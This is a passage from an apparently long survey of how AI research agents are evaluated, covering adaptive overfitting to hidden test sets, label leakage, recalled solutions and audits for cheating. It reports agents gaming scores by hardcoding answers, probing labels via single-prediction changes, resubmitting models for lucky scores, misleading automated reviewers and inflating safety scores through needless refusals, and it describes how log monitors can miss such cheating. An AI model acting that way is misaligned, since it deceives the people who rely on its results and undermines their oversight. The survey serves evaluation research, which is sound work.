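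Extra compute can also widen the selection gap by improving an agent's best submission more than its chosen one. On 14 of the harder competitions, one 12-hour session had an oracle score of 63.2 and an official score of 58.8. Running three sessions in parallel raised the oracle score to 70.4, but the official score only to 59.8. With 24 hours, going from one session to three widened the gap from 2.8 to 4.0 points. When the three sessions could also exchange messages, the gap reached 9.7 points, and the medal rate was 33.3% for the chosen submissions, compared with 53.0% for the oracle's. Exchanging messages evidently didn't give the sessions a common standard for judging their candidates.

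### Gaps between validation and test scores

Computing a selection gap requires a hidden-test score for every candidate, but many benchmarks test only the one with the best validation score. They can still report a *validation-to-test gap*, the difference between that submission's validation score and its hidden-test score. This measures how much the validation score overstated the result, but it can't show whether the agent had a better candidate.

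*FML-bench* defines the gap as the absolute difference between the normalized improvements on the validation and test data. The six agents' average gaps range from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, which is substantial next to their mean test improvements of 0.132 to 0.193. But an absolute difference doesn't show whether validation scores were too high or too low. An agent whose validation score is 0.03 too high in half of its runs and 0.03 too low in the other half has an average gap of 0.03, although its validation scores are right on average. *FML-bench* found no significant correlation between a run's gap and its test improvement (ρ = 0.097, *p* = 0.08).

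Bespoke Labs keeps the sign. For each model, it averages the time-averaged validation score *V* and the corresponding hidden-test score *T* over all tasks, then computes

relative gap = (*V* − *T*)/max(|*V*|, |*T*|).

A model with *V* = 0.60 and *T* = 0.54 has a relative gap of 0.10, meaning its test score is 10% lower than its validation score.

Bespoke Labs cautions that the gap alone does not prove overfitting. Among the 50 equally good candidates, the winner has a gap of 2.5 points only because it was picked for its high validation score, and its test accuracy is the same as if the agent had picked at random. A gap can also appear because the test examples are harder than the validation examples, in which case even an untuned method would show it. Running the untouched baseline on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from the data.

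A falling test score is more direct evidence of overfitting. Bespoke Labs shows a run in which Claude Fable 5.1, trying to speed up text generation on ordinary processors, reached a new best validation score while its hidden-test score dropped. A single drop is weak evidence, because a new submission that is really no better than the previous best is about as likely to score lower on the test as higher. Overfitting would be a likelier explanation than chance if the test score kept falling over many new validation records, and if the same pattern appeared in repeated runs.

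## What repeated scoring does to a hidden test set

An agent's score on a set of examples reveals something about their labels. If the agent uses that score to decide what to try next, this *adaptive reuse* of the data can raise the score without improving the model, even if the agent never sees a label. It can inflate test scores in ResearchGym and NatureBench, where agents can get their official score on request, and validation scores in AutoResearchExam.

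### Learning labels from scores

*The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, describes an attack that needs no machine learning. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden labels, each 0 or 1 at random. A contestant submits 500 files of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%, about half of them. The contestant then submits one more file, which gives each example the answer that most of the kept files gave.

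The kept files average only about 0.6 points better than chance, but the majority vote combines their small advantages. The final file scores about 58% on these 4,000 labels and 50% on any others. The best of the 500 random files would have scored only about 52.4%. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the attack's gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain.

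### Why the usual guarantee fails

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a test score is likely to be from the truth. Suppose someone chose a model without using the *n* test examples, and each example contributes between 0 and 1 to the average. The probability that the test score is off by more than ε is then at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* such models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most *k* times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting this probability to δ and solving for the margin gives

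ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ)/(2*n*)).

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one model and 2.8 points for 50 models. Testing more models widens the margin only a little, as long as nobody used the test scores to design them.

An agent that reads its first score before designing its second model breaks this condition, because the second model then depends on the particular test examples. Hoeffding's inequality therefore no longer applies directly to the second model.

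Counting every model the agent could have submitted restores the guarantee. If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of scores leads to a particular next model, and the list of these models doesn't depend on the real test labels. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for every model on the list, and *k* becomes the length of the list. An exact accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so there are 5,001⁴⁹ possible sequences of scores before the 50th submission.

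| What the agent learns while it works | Possible models | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one model | 1 | 1.9 |
| Nothing, 50 models | 50 | 2.8 |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | about 10¹⁵ | 6.2 |
| 50 accuracies, rounded to a whole percent | about 10⁹⁸ | 15.2 |
| 50 exact accuracies | about 10¹⁸¹ | 20.5 |

The logarithm of the number of possible models is a *description length*, the amount of information needed to specify which of them the agent produced. The margin grows with the square root of the description length. It holds for any agent, including one that is trying to cheat, so an ordinary agent's scores may be off by far less than the margin.

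### The Ladder

The Ladder is a leaderboard that reveals less about the hidden test set than an ordinary leaderboard does. It compares each submission's score with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a step of one percentage point, it can publish only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions it receives.

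On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the best score can grow in proportion to √*k*. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which barely grows with the number of submissions. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*). The Ladder gets around the problem of adaptive reuse by keeping the best score accurate without guaranteeing an accurate score for every submission.

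A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt tested it on 4,000 labels with a majority-vote attack adapted to be more effective against the Ladder. The attack inflated the score only slightly, but it greatly inflated the score on the ordinary leaderboard.

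They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Since this contest had little overfitting, the replay suggests that the Ladder does little harm, but it can't show how much the Ladder helps in practice.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw only the public scores during each competition, so repeatedly adjusting their submissions in response should have made those scores too high.

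In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within two points and centred on zero. The five competitions with larger differences all had unusual data. Three had very small test sets, one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and one had public and private examples that were not comparable samples. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the differences for these submissions were at most about one point.

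The largest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. With that many random submissions and labels, the majority-vote attack would gain about eight points, so the contestants were evidently doing something very different. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable.

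That doubt doesn't readily apply to research agents. These data come from Kaggle contests, which limit how often contestants may submit. The 35,247 submissions also came from many teams, each adapting mainly to its own scores. A research agent can make hundreds of submissions in a single run and use every score.

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the good results. If people use their scores only to check whether the latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

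### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues designed their compression experiment to test another explanation, that successful machine-learning strategies are short. In the experiment, a fresh agent rebuilds a model from a very short prompt.

Their eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The first agent, the explorer, worked for up to several hundred iterations. The prompts were limited to 32 or 64 tokens and were checked for missing or ambiguous details in up to four rounds. The fresh agent, the reproducer, was told not to search over settings.

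The explorers set 41 new best scores. For 38 of them, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result with either prompt length. The three failures were on the two image classification tasks (two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10), where the short prompts left out necessary details. On the language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8 because the prompt no longer had room for choices such as the batch size.

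As a control, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank prompt on six datasets. These reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains depended on the prompt.

The 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks, though. With a blank prompt, reproducers averaged 91.1% on film-review sentiment and 79.2% on census incomes. The best models that explorers found with one-bit feedback scored 94.3% and 81.9%, so reproducers' average scores were within 5% of them even with a blank prompt. The sharp drop at 8 tokens on language modelling is stronger evidence that the prompts conveyed the strategy.

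The experiment also gives the explanation better support than the formal guarantee does. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token limit still allows so many prompts that the margin on 5,000 examples is almost 20 points, about as large as for 50 exact scores. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, since it treats every string of tokens, including nonsense, as equally likely. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

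### One bit per submission

On all eight datasets, explorers that learned only whether each model beat their previous best did at least as well as explorers that saw full scores. Full scores may have added little because the explorers were often choosing between very different strategies, where even a yes-or-no answer is informative.

This kind of feedback gives a much better guarantee, and it covers the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and stopped the run after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the *j*-th improvement, the explorer's model depends on which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining *j* − 1 improvements, so there are C(49, *j* − 1) possibilities. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements gives

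ε_*j* = √(ln(2 × C(49, *j* − 1) × 7/0.05)/(2*n*)).

For 5,000 validation examples, the margins are:

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence. If the intervals around two of the explorer's models don't overlap, the later model really is better. This guarantee holds only if the researchers fix both limits before the run, rather than looking at the results and then choosing the limits that give the smallest margin.

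For accuracies far from 50%, a more precise calculation gives narrower intervals. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored 94%, the interval runs from 2.5 points below the validation score to 2.0 points above it, instead of 4.7 points either way. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which is within the intervals.

All these guarantees assume that the agent has no other source of information about the validation set. A model that memorized some of the examples during pretraining would violate this assumption.

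### Overfitting on purpose

If short prompts can carry only general strategies, gains from memorizing the validation set should disappear when a fresh agent rebuilds the model. Bertran and colleagues tested this with the explorers that had the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and adding wrong labels. The explorers did train on the validation data.

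Bertran and colleagues then tried to detect, without the holdout data, the 38 of 102 checkpoints where the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. They flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than that of a reproducer with a 128-token prompt:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

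The method flagged every overfitted checkpoint (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). Of the flagged checkpoints, 86% were overfitted, but this share depends on how common overfitting is. If only 5% of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the flags would be correct.

The test was also easy, because the agents overfitted so blatantly. An agent that gained two points by adapting to its scores would usually stay below the 5% threshold, although two points can decide a comparison between agents. Compression is therefore better for finding gross exploitation than for correcting a leaderboard.

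### A loop whose gains mostly disappeared

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, got much less encouraging results. Their agent edited a training program or prompt program 300 times and kept each change that improved one fixed metric. They measured progress on *audit* tests that the agent never saw. Only 38% to 49% of the gains on the agent's own metric carried over to the audit tests, depending on the task. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on one task, the share was 31%, compared with 46% after 300.

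For comparison, He and colleagues ran a random search, which drew its edits from a fixed list that the language model had written at the start. A larger share of its gains carried over, between 74% and 81%. But multiplying the gains by these shares shows that the agent still made slightly more progress on the audit tests:

| Task | Agent, own metric | Agent, audit | Random search, own metric | Random search, audit |
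|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt design | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All values are gains in percentage points. Adapting to the scores did no harm here, but it made the agent look about twice as good as random search even though its advantage on the audit tests was small.

These results are compatible with those of Bertran and colleagues, who used validation and holdout examples from the same source. In the reasoning task of He and colleagues, the agent was scored on its accuracy on school-level word problems, while the audit used science questions and competition mathematics. An agent can get better at word problems in general without improving at the other two. He and colleagues checked for such a mismatch with 12 edits from published recipes, and 93% of the gains from those edits carried over to the audit,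 so the audit tests do detect general improvements. Determining whether an agent overfit to particular examples or specialized in one kind of problem would require new word problems from the original source.

### Limits, coarse feedback and untouched data

In theory, coarser feedback protects a test set better than a moderate cap on submissions. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 9.0 points after ten exact scores but only 6.2 after 50 yes-or-no answers. Rounding scores to a whole percent helps less, as the margin is still 15.2 points after 50 rounded scores.

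A cap on submissions can also change how agents work. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had agents invent watermarks for text written by language models. The first agent could make four submissions to a private grader, and each later agent could make one. The researchers found that this led to more creative ideas and less tuning of settings. However, each new agent could read all earlier results, and the grader evaluated 52 watermarks in total. A cap on each agent doesn't limit how much a series of agents can learn from the same test data, so the researchers evaluated two selected watermarks on a separate held-out set.

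In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that only very tight submission caps, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed deliberate gaming. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. One was to change a single prediction and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On 5,000 examples, a Ladder with a one-point step would hide the result of such a change, because one label moves the accuracy by only 0.02 points.

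An untouched test set gives the strongest guarantee. If the agent submits one final model and nobody has used the set before, 5,000 examples give the 1.9-point margin that applies to a fixed model, however often the agent queried its validation data. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a study of agents that improve harnesses, runs the held-out evaluation only after the candidate is frozen and rejects any candidate that fails, with no further tuning. *MAGNET* (2026) uses a single evaluation set for error analysis, model selection and deciding when to stop, but it warns that this risks adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

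He and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which the harness checks the audit tests every ten iterations and undoes recent changes if the agent's own metric has risen too far above the audit score. To see whether repeated checks made the audit tests less reliable, they kept a third group of *blind* tests that they used only once per run. The share of gains that carried over to the blind tests rose from 41% to 62%, while the gain on the agent's own metric fell by about 5%. Scores on the blind tests were only slightly worse than on the audit tests, and the difference was just as large for methods that never read the audit tests. Thirty checks per run therefore seem to have had little effect on the audit tests' reliability, probably because the agent never saw the scores and the harness used them only to decide whether to continue or go back.

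A held-out set can also show when an agent's extra work is wasted. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026), agents wrote software that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts. In two of three runs, OpenAI's Codex reduced its error score on the visible recordings to about 0.008, but scored 0.079 and 0.087 on held-out ones. Claude Code's best run had a much worse visible score, 0.044, and almost the same held-out score, 0.080. Codex's extra tuning apparently didn't improve results on new recordings, but it didn't make them worse either.

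## Gaming, leakage and memorized answers

An agent that tunes its solution too closely to its scores has usually still built something that works, though less well than the score suggests. A score can also rise without better research in three ways. The agent can exploit a *shortcut*, a flaw in the data or scoring program that rewards something other than the intended improvement. It can benefit from *leakage*, when hidden test answers reach it through a file, server or website. Or it can *recall* a published solution from its language model's training data.

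New test data expose an agent that copied leaked labels, because those labels don't help it on other examples. They don't expose a recalled solution, which is a real method and works as well on new examples as on old ones, but doesn't show that the agent could have invented it. A shortcut also keeps working wherever the data have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues saw this in their mathematics and coding tasks, where agents found patterns that predicted the labels without the kind of training the experiment was about. The resulting ideas also did well on separate test sets meant to differ from the training data. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

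Some shortcuts don't look like cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents trained other models to behave more safely. In one week-long experiment, an automated audit scored the trained models. A model can improve its audit score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model did. Of 340 scored models, 73 failed at least one check, and 69 of those failed the refusal check. The best rejected model scored 48.0 and the best accepted one 21.6, so the reported result would have more than doubled without the checks.

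### Memorized answers in the recitation study

Askarbekuly and colleagues introduced the held-out recordings, on which Codex's extra tuning made no difference, in the second round of their study. In the first round, the agents improved their verse-finding programs on the same transcripts that determined their scores, and when a program made a mistake, the error report showed the correct verse numbers.

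Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to an hour. Claude's final programs had an average error score of 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, although all six used much the same algorithm. By the 13th experiment, when Claude's runs had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088. It gained the rest of its lead later, largely by writing special cases for individual recordings, which the instructions did not forbid. Codex's final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers, though these counts may include a few legitimate constants, while Claude's contained none. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the official answers would have, because the official answers for two recordings were inconsistent.

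In the second round, no program contained memorized verse numbers, and the difference in error between the agents shrank from elevenfold to a factor of 1.4. Codex's error averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings and Claude's averaged 0.121. These averages exclude the part of the score that measures whether a program recognizes recordings with no recitation. Only two held-out recordings tested this, and one Codex program got one of them wrong. That mistake added 0.5 to that program's error and put Codex behind Claude on the full score, at 0.251 against 0.121.

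Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They added held-out recordings, told the agents about them, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated the runs from each other. In their conclusion, they credit the second change, "one paragraph of disclosure", with ending the memorization. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects and expect disclosure alone to explain less than the whole effect. Removing the answers may have mattered more, because Codex had been copying them.

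### Leaked labels on MLE-bench

Some leaks happen by accident during data preparation. In the MLE-bench repository, Chan and colleagues list four competitions whose public files reveal test answers, in most cases enough for a perfect or nearly perfect score. The maintainers postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating existing leaderboard entries. These four of the 75 competitions can raise an agent's medal rate by as much as 5.3 percentage points, which is more than the 3.1 points that separated second and fifth place on the leaderboard in early 2026.

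That leaderboard also has a column for known leakage, which the maintainers tick when an entry's team reports that its agent used leaked test labels. Only the top two entries had the mark: Disarray, with medals in 77.8% of competitions, and LoongFlow, with 62.7%. When hundredwz (2026) submitted LoongFlow's results in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, another user objected that private test scores had guided the agent's search from one solution to the next. The mark confirms leakage but doesn't show how it happened. Unmarked entries may also have used leaked labels, because the mark depends on disclosure, and 11 of the 24 unmarked entries had no public source code.

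Some agents also have a library of advice collected from past competitions, which may include winning solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), the developers of such libraries typically don't report whether they excluded those tasks. Concerns about whether using these libraries is fair are one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

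### Recall from training

A language model may have learned a solution in training even if its harness contains no library. The MLE-bench competitions are public, and the papers behind *NatureBench* appeared between 2022 and 2025, so a recent model's training data may describe the winning methods.

Some of the clearest evidence that models retain benchmark material comes from outside machine-learning research. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appear only in those tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. A related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, produced possible hidden rules on 14.3% of tasks when it worked normally and on 51.5% when the researchers supplied the beginning of its reasoning. Reading an agent's ordinary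 logs may therefore miss much of what the model remembers, although some of the extra rules could be good guesses.

Looking up answers can greatly raise an agent's accuracy on the runs where it happens. *Glasseek* (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. One agent, Agents-A1, found leaked benchmark answers or similar material in 11.2% of its runs and was right in 91.6% of those. When the harness blocked the leaks, its accuracy on the same questions fell to 46.5%. Its overall accuracy fell by only 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%, because most runs had no leak.

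### How often audits find cheating

Chen and colleagues audited 1,601 methods that their agents had proposed and excluded 39 of them, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

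*NatureBench* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to check each run for fabricated output, recovered answers and similar shortcuts, and withholds the score if the judge finds any. Its completion figures imply that the judge rejected 34 of 1,062 scored runs. Of these, 13 were by GPT-5.5 and none were by the two Claude Opus agents.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs of coding and security tests in 2025. On a set of 498 software bugs, it found five where OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the bug.

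| Source | What it counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Cheating, successful or not | 2.4% |
| *NatureBench*, all twelve models | Scored runs judged invalid | 3.2% |
| *NatureBench*, GPT-5.5 only | Scored runs judged invalid | 14.6% |
| CAISI, o4-mini on software bugs | Successful overfitting to the tests | 1.0% |
| *Glasseek*, Agents-A1 | Runs with leaked material from the web | 11.2% |

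These rates are hard to compare because each source counts something different. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model it tested on one set of security challenges tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the Claude agents in *NatureBench* could also partly reflect how the judge, itself a Claude model, assesses different agents' work.

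Withholding a score can also understate an agent's ability. *NatureBench* counts a rejected run as a miss, but Agents-A1 could still answer nearly half of its leaked questions once the leaks were blocked. Rerunning the task with the loophole closed would give a fairer estimate.

### What the checks miss

Code review can stop some cheating before it produces a score. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 reads each training program and approves it only if it uses no benchmark data, no larger model and no training answers written by the agent. A second monitor checks that the program matches the agent's description of it. The evaluator scores only approved code, and any edit requires a new approval. But code review can't prevent resubmitting a model, the most common kind of cheating in the study, because that requires no change to approved code. A reviewer may also overlook a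 shortcut nobody has thought of yet.

Lyu and colleagues rely less on a reviewer's judgment. In MLS-Bench, agents can edit only the component under study and cannot change the evaluation code. On tasks that involve changing the model, the grader also rejects any model with too many trainable parameters. These rules block the exploits that the designers foresaw, such as raising the score just by making the model bigger.

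An audit after the run can cover everything the agent did, including its reasoning, but the logs are often too long for a language model to read at once. Chen and colleagues split each log into chunks, have Claude Sonnet 5 rate how suspicious each chunk is from 1 to 5, and flag the run if any chunk scores at least 4. This makes false alarms likely in long runs. If each chunk of a run without cheating had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-chunk run would have a 39% chance of being flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore reads every flagged run in full. This second reading removes false alarms, but it can't find cheating in runs that the first reading cleared.

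Few audits come with measured error rates. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, uses a deliberately oversensitive search of its logs for words that might indicate a leak. The search produced 348 hits on seven tasks, and human readers found that none was a real leak. For instance, agents had used "ground truth" for test cases they had made up themselves. Such a search can therefore require a lot of human checking, and these results don't show how many leaks it would miss.

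Misses are harder to measure because someone has to find the cheating that the audit missed. CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. Bertran and colleagues' compression test caught every badly overfitted model, but the overfitting there was blatant.

If an audit catches a share *s* of all cheating and people remove its false alarms, the true rate is the reported rate divided by *s*. The 2.4% that Chen and colleagues report would become 4.9% if their audit caught only half. Checking a small sample by hand wouldn't rule that out. Suppose people read 100 random runs from the 1,562 that the audit cleared and found no cheating. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of the cleared runs could still involve cheating, which is about 46 runs, more than the 39 the audit found. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to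 evade detection, so an audit that works on them might miss more cheating by agents that were.

A model can't have memorized solutions to tasks newer than its training data, but this protection lasts only until developers train the next model, as the jump from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench suggests. A new task can also be a close variant of an old one. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access may find the solution online even if the task appeared after the model's release.

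*NatureBench* and Lyu and colleagues turn off web search for this reason, but this doesn't remove what the model remembers or what is already on the machine. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. In the recitation study, a Codex run read earlier logs and another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded that run and gave each later one a fresh copy of the files. Turning off the internet may not hurt an agent's performance much, at least on some tasks. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they tried it, though they ran each setting only once.

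Lyu and colleagues also make recall less useful by including the strongest method they could reproduce as a baseline and giving the agent its code. An agent that only remembers this method has no advantage over one that reads the files, and neither is likely to beat the baseline. This protects only claims of beating the best human method. An agent that resubmitted that method on every task would still score higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did on average, so a score at that level doesn't require invention. An agent could also beat the baseline from memory if it knew a stronger method that the researchers had failed to reproduce or didn't know about.

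## Whether a high score carries over to other data and models

A hidden test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. In MLE-bench, it is often a random tenth of the same files. A good score on such a set shows that a solution works on new examples of the same kind, but not that its training method would help on another dataset or a larger model, which people need to know if they want to use the method with their own data and models.

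Researchers can test this by changing more than the examples:

| What is new | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the same source | The solution doesn't just fit the examples used to develop it | Whether it depends on quirks of the whole source |
| Another dataset | The method doesn't depend on one dataset's quirks | Quirks that both datasets share |
| Another benchmark | The gain isn't specific to one way of measuring it | Problems that neither benchmark measures |
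| Another model | The method doesn't depend on one model's abilities | Models that are much larger or trained differently |
| Real use | The method helps in that setting | Whether it would help in other settings |

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize MLE-bench and similar benchmarks for testing a method only on the dataset the agent used to develop it. Their task generator uses different datasets for development and testing. For example, an agent might develop a loss function, the formula that a model minimizes during training, on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The grader then uses it to train a new classifier on a third collection, CIFAR-100, which the agent knew nothing about. Methods often did worse on the new datasets. Goldie and colleagues accept that testing on the original dataset is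 sometimes enough, such as when a company only needs a model for its own data.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that this stands in for a future problem in which people (represented here by the weak teacher) have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

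The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. In the main task, the student had to learn to judge which of two chat answers is better, using the teacher's often mistaken labels. The score was the gap closed between the teacher (the baseline) and the same student trained on correct labels (the reference), so a student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

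Part of the test data came from the same collections as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and the rest came from two different collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these closed 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared their findings and code, then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and closed 0.97 of it at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight. In a run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human score.

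The agents could submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is not a clean hidden-test score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

### From chat answers to mathematics, code and production

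Wen and colleagues provide better evidence from two tasks they had reserved for testing transfer. One task was to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct, and the other was to judge whether computer programs are correct. They applied two methods from the chat task to each, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged.

The best method closed 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second method closed 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own judgment before training, and that judgment is much weaker on code than on mathematics. If Wen and colleagues had tested only mathematics, both methods would have appeared to transfer well. Two methods and two new tasks are too few to show how often agents' methods transfer.

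Wen and colleagues also tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had closed 0.78 of the gap on the chat task, not 0.97.

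In this method, the strong model is prompted to choose the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders. The method also estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, and combines the two sources into corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, because they had the model choose A or B without letting it reason first.

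A gain within the noise could reflect a small benefit or none. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so the weak preferences are a plausible but unproven explanation for the poor result.

### Ten alignment failures and an unseen benchmark

In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues made the agents optimize several benchmarks together. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained open models with about two to seven billion parameters, and each team tried to reduce one of ten alignment failures:

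- sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong
- giving in to jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the agents optimized the geometric mean of how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed on three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, measured the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, it tested a model that uses tools. For power seeking and privacy violations, it was only another part of a benchmark the agents had optimized for, which makes it a weaker test.

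Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. This is a weak test, because a method could pass it while keeping only a small part of its gain.

Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool for automated audits. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a new scenario and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and another rates the model's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The original models had at most about seven billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small compared with leading commercial models.

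Optimizing several benchmarks seems to have been important for getting gains to carry over. When a team optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three jailbreak teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. The agents hadn't seen their own benchmarks' test examples either, so an ordinary hidden test set would have made all these methods look successful.

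A higher score on the optimized benchmarks also did not always mean safer behaviour in the audits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
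| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The top half of the ranking may mostly reflect how well methods fit the benchmarks, or these small models may not be able to get much safer. Chen and colleagues point out that eight methods are also too few to rule out slow, steady gains.

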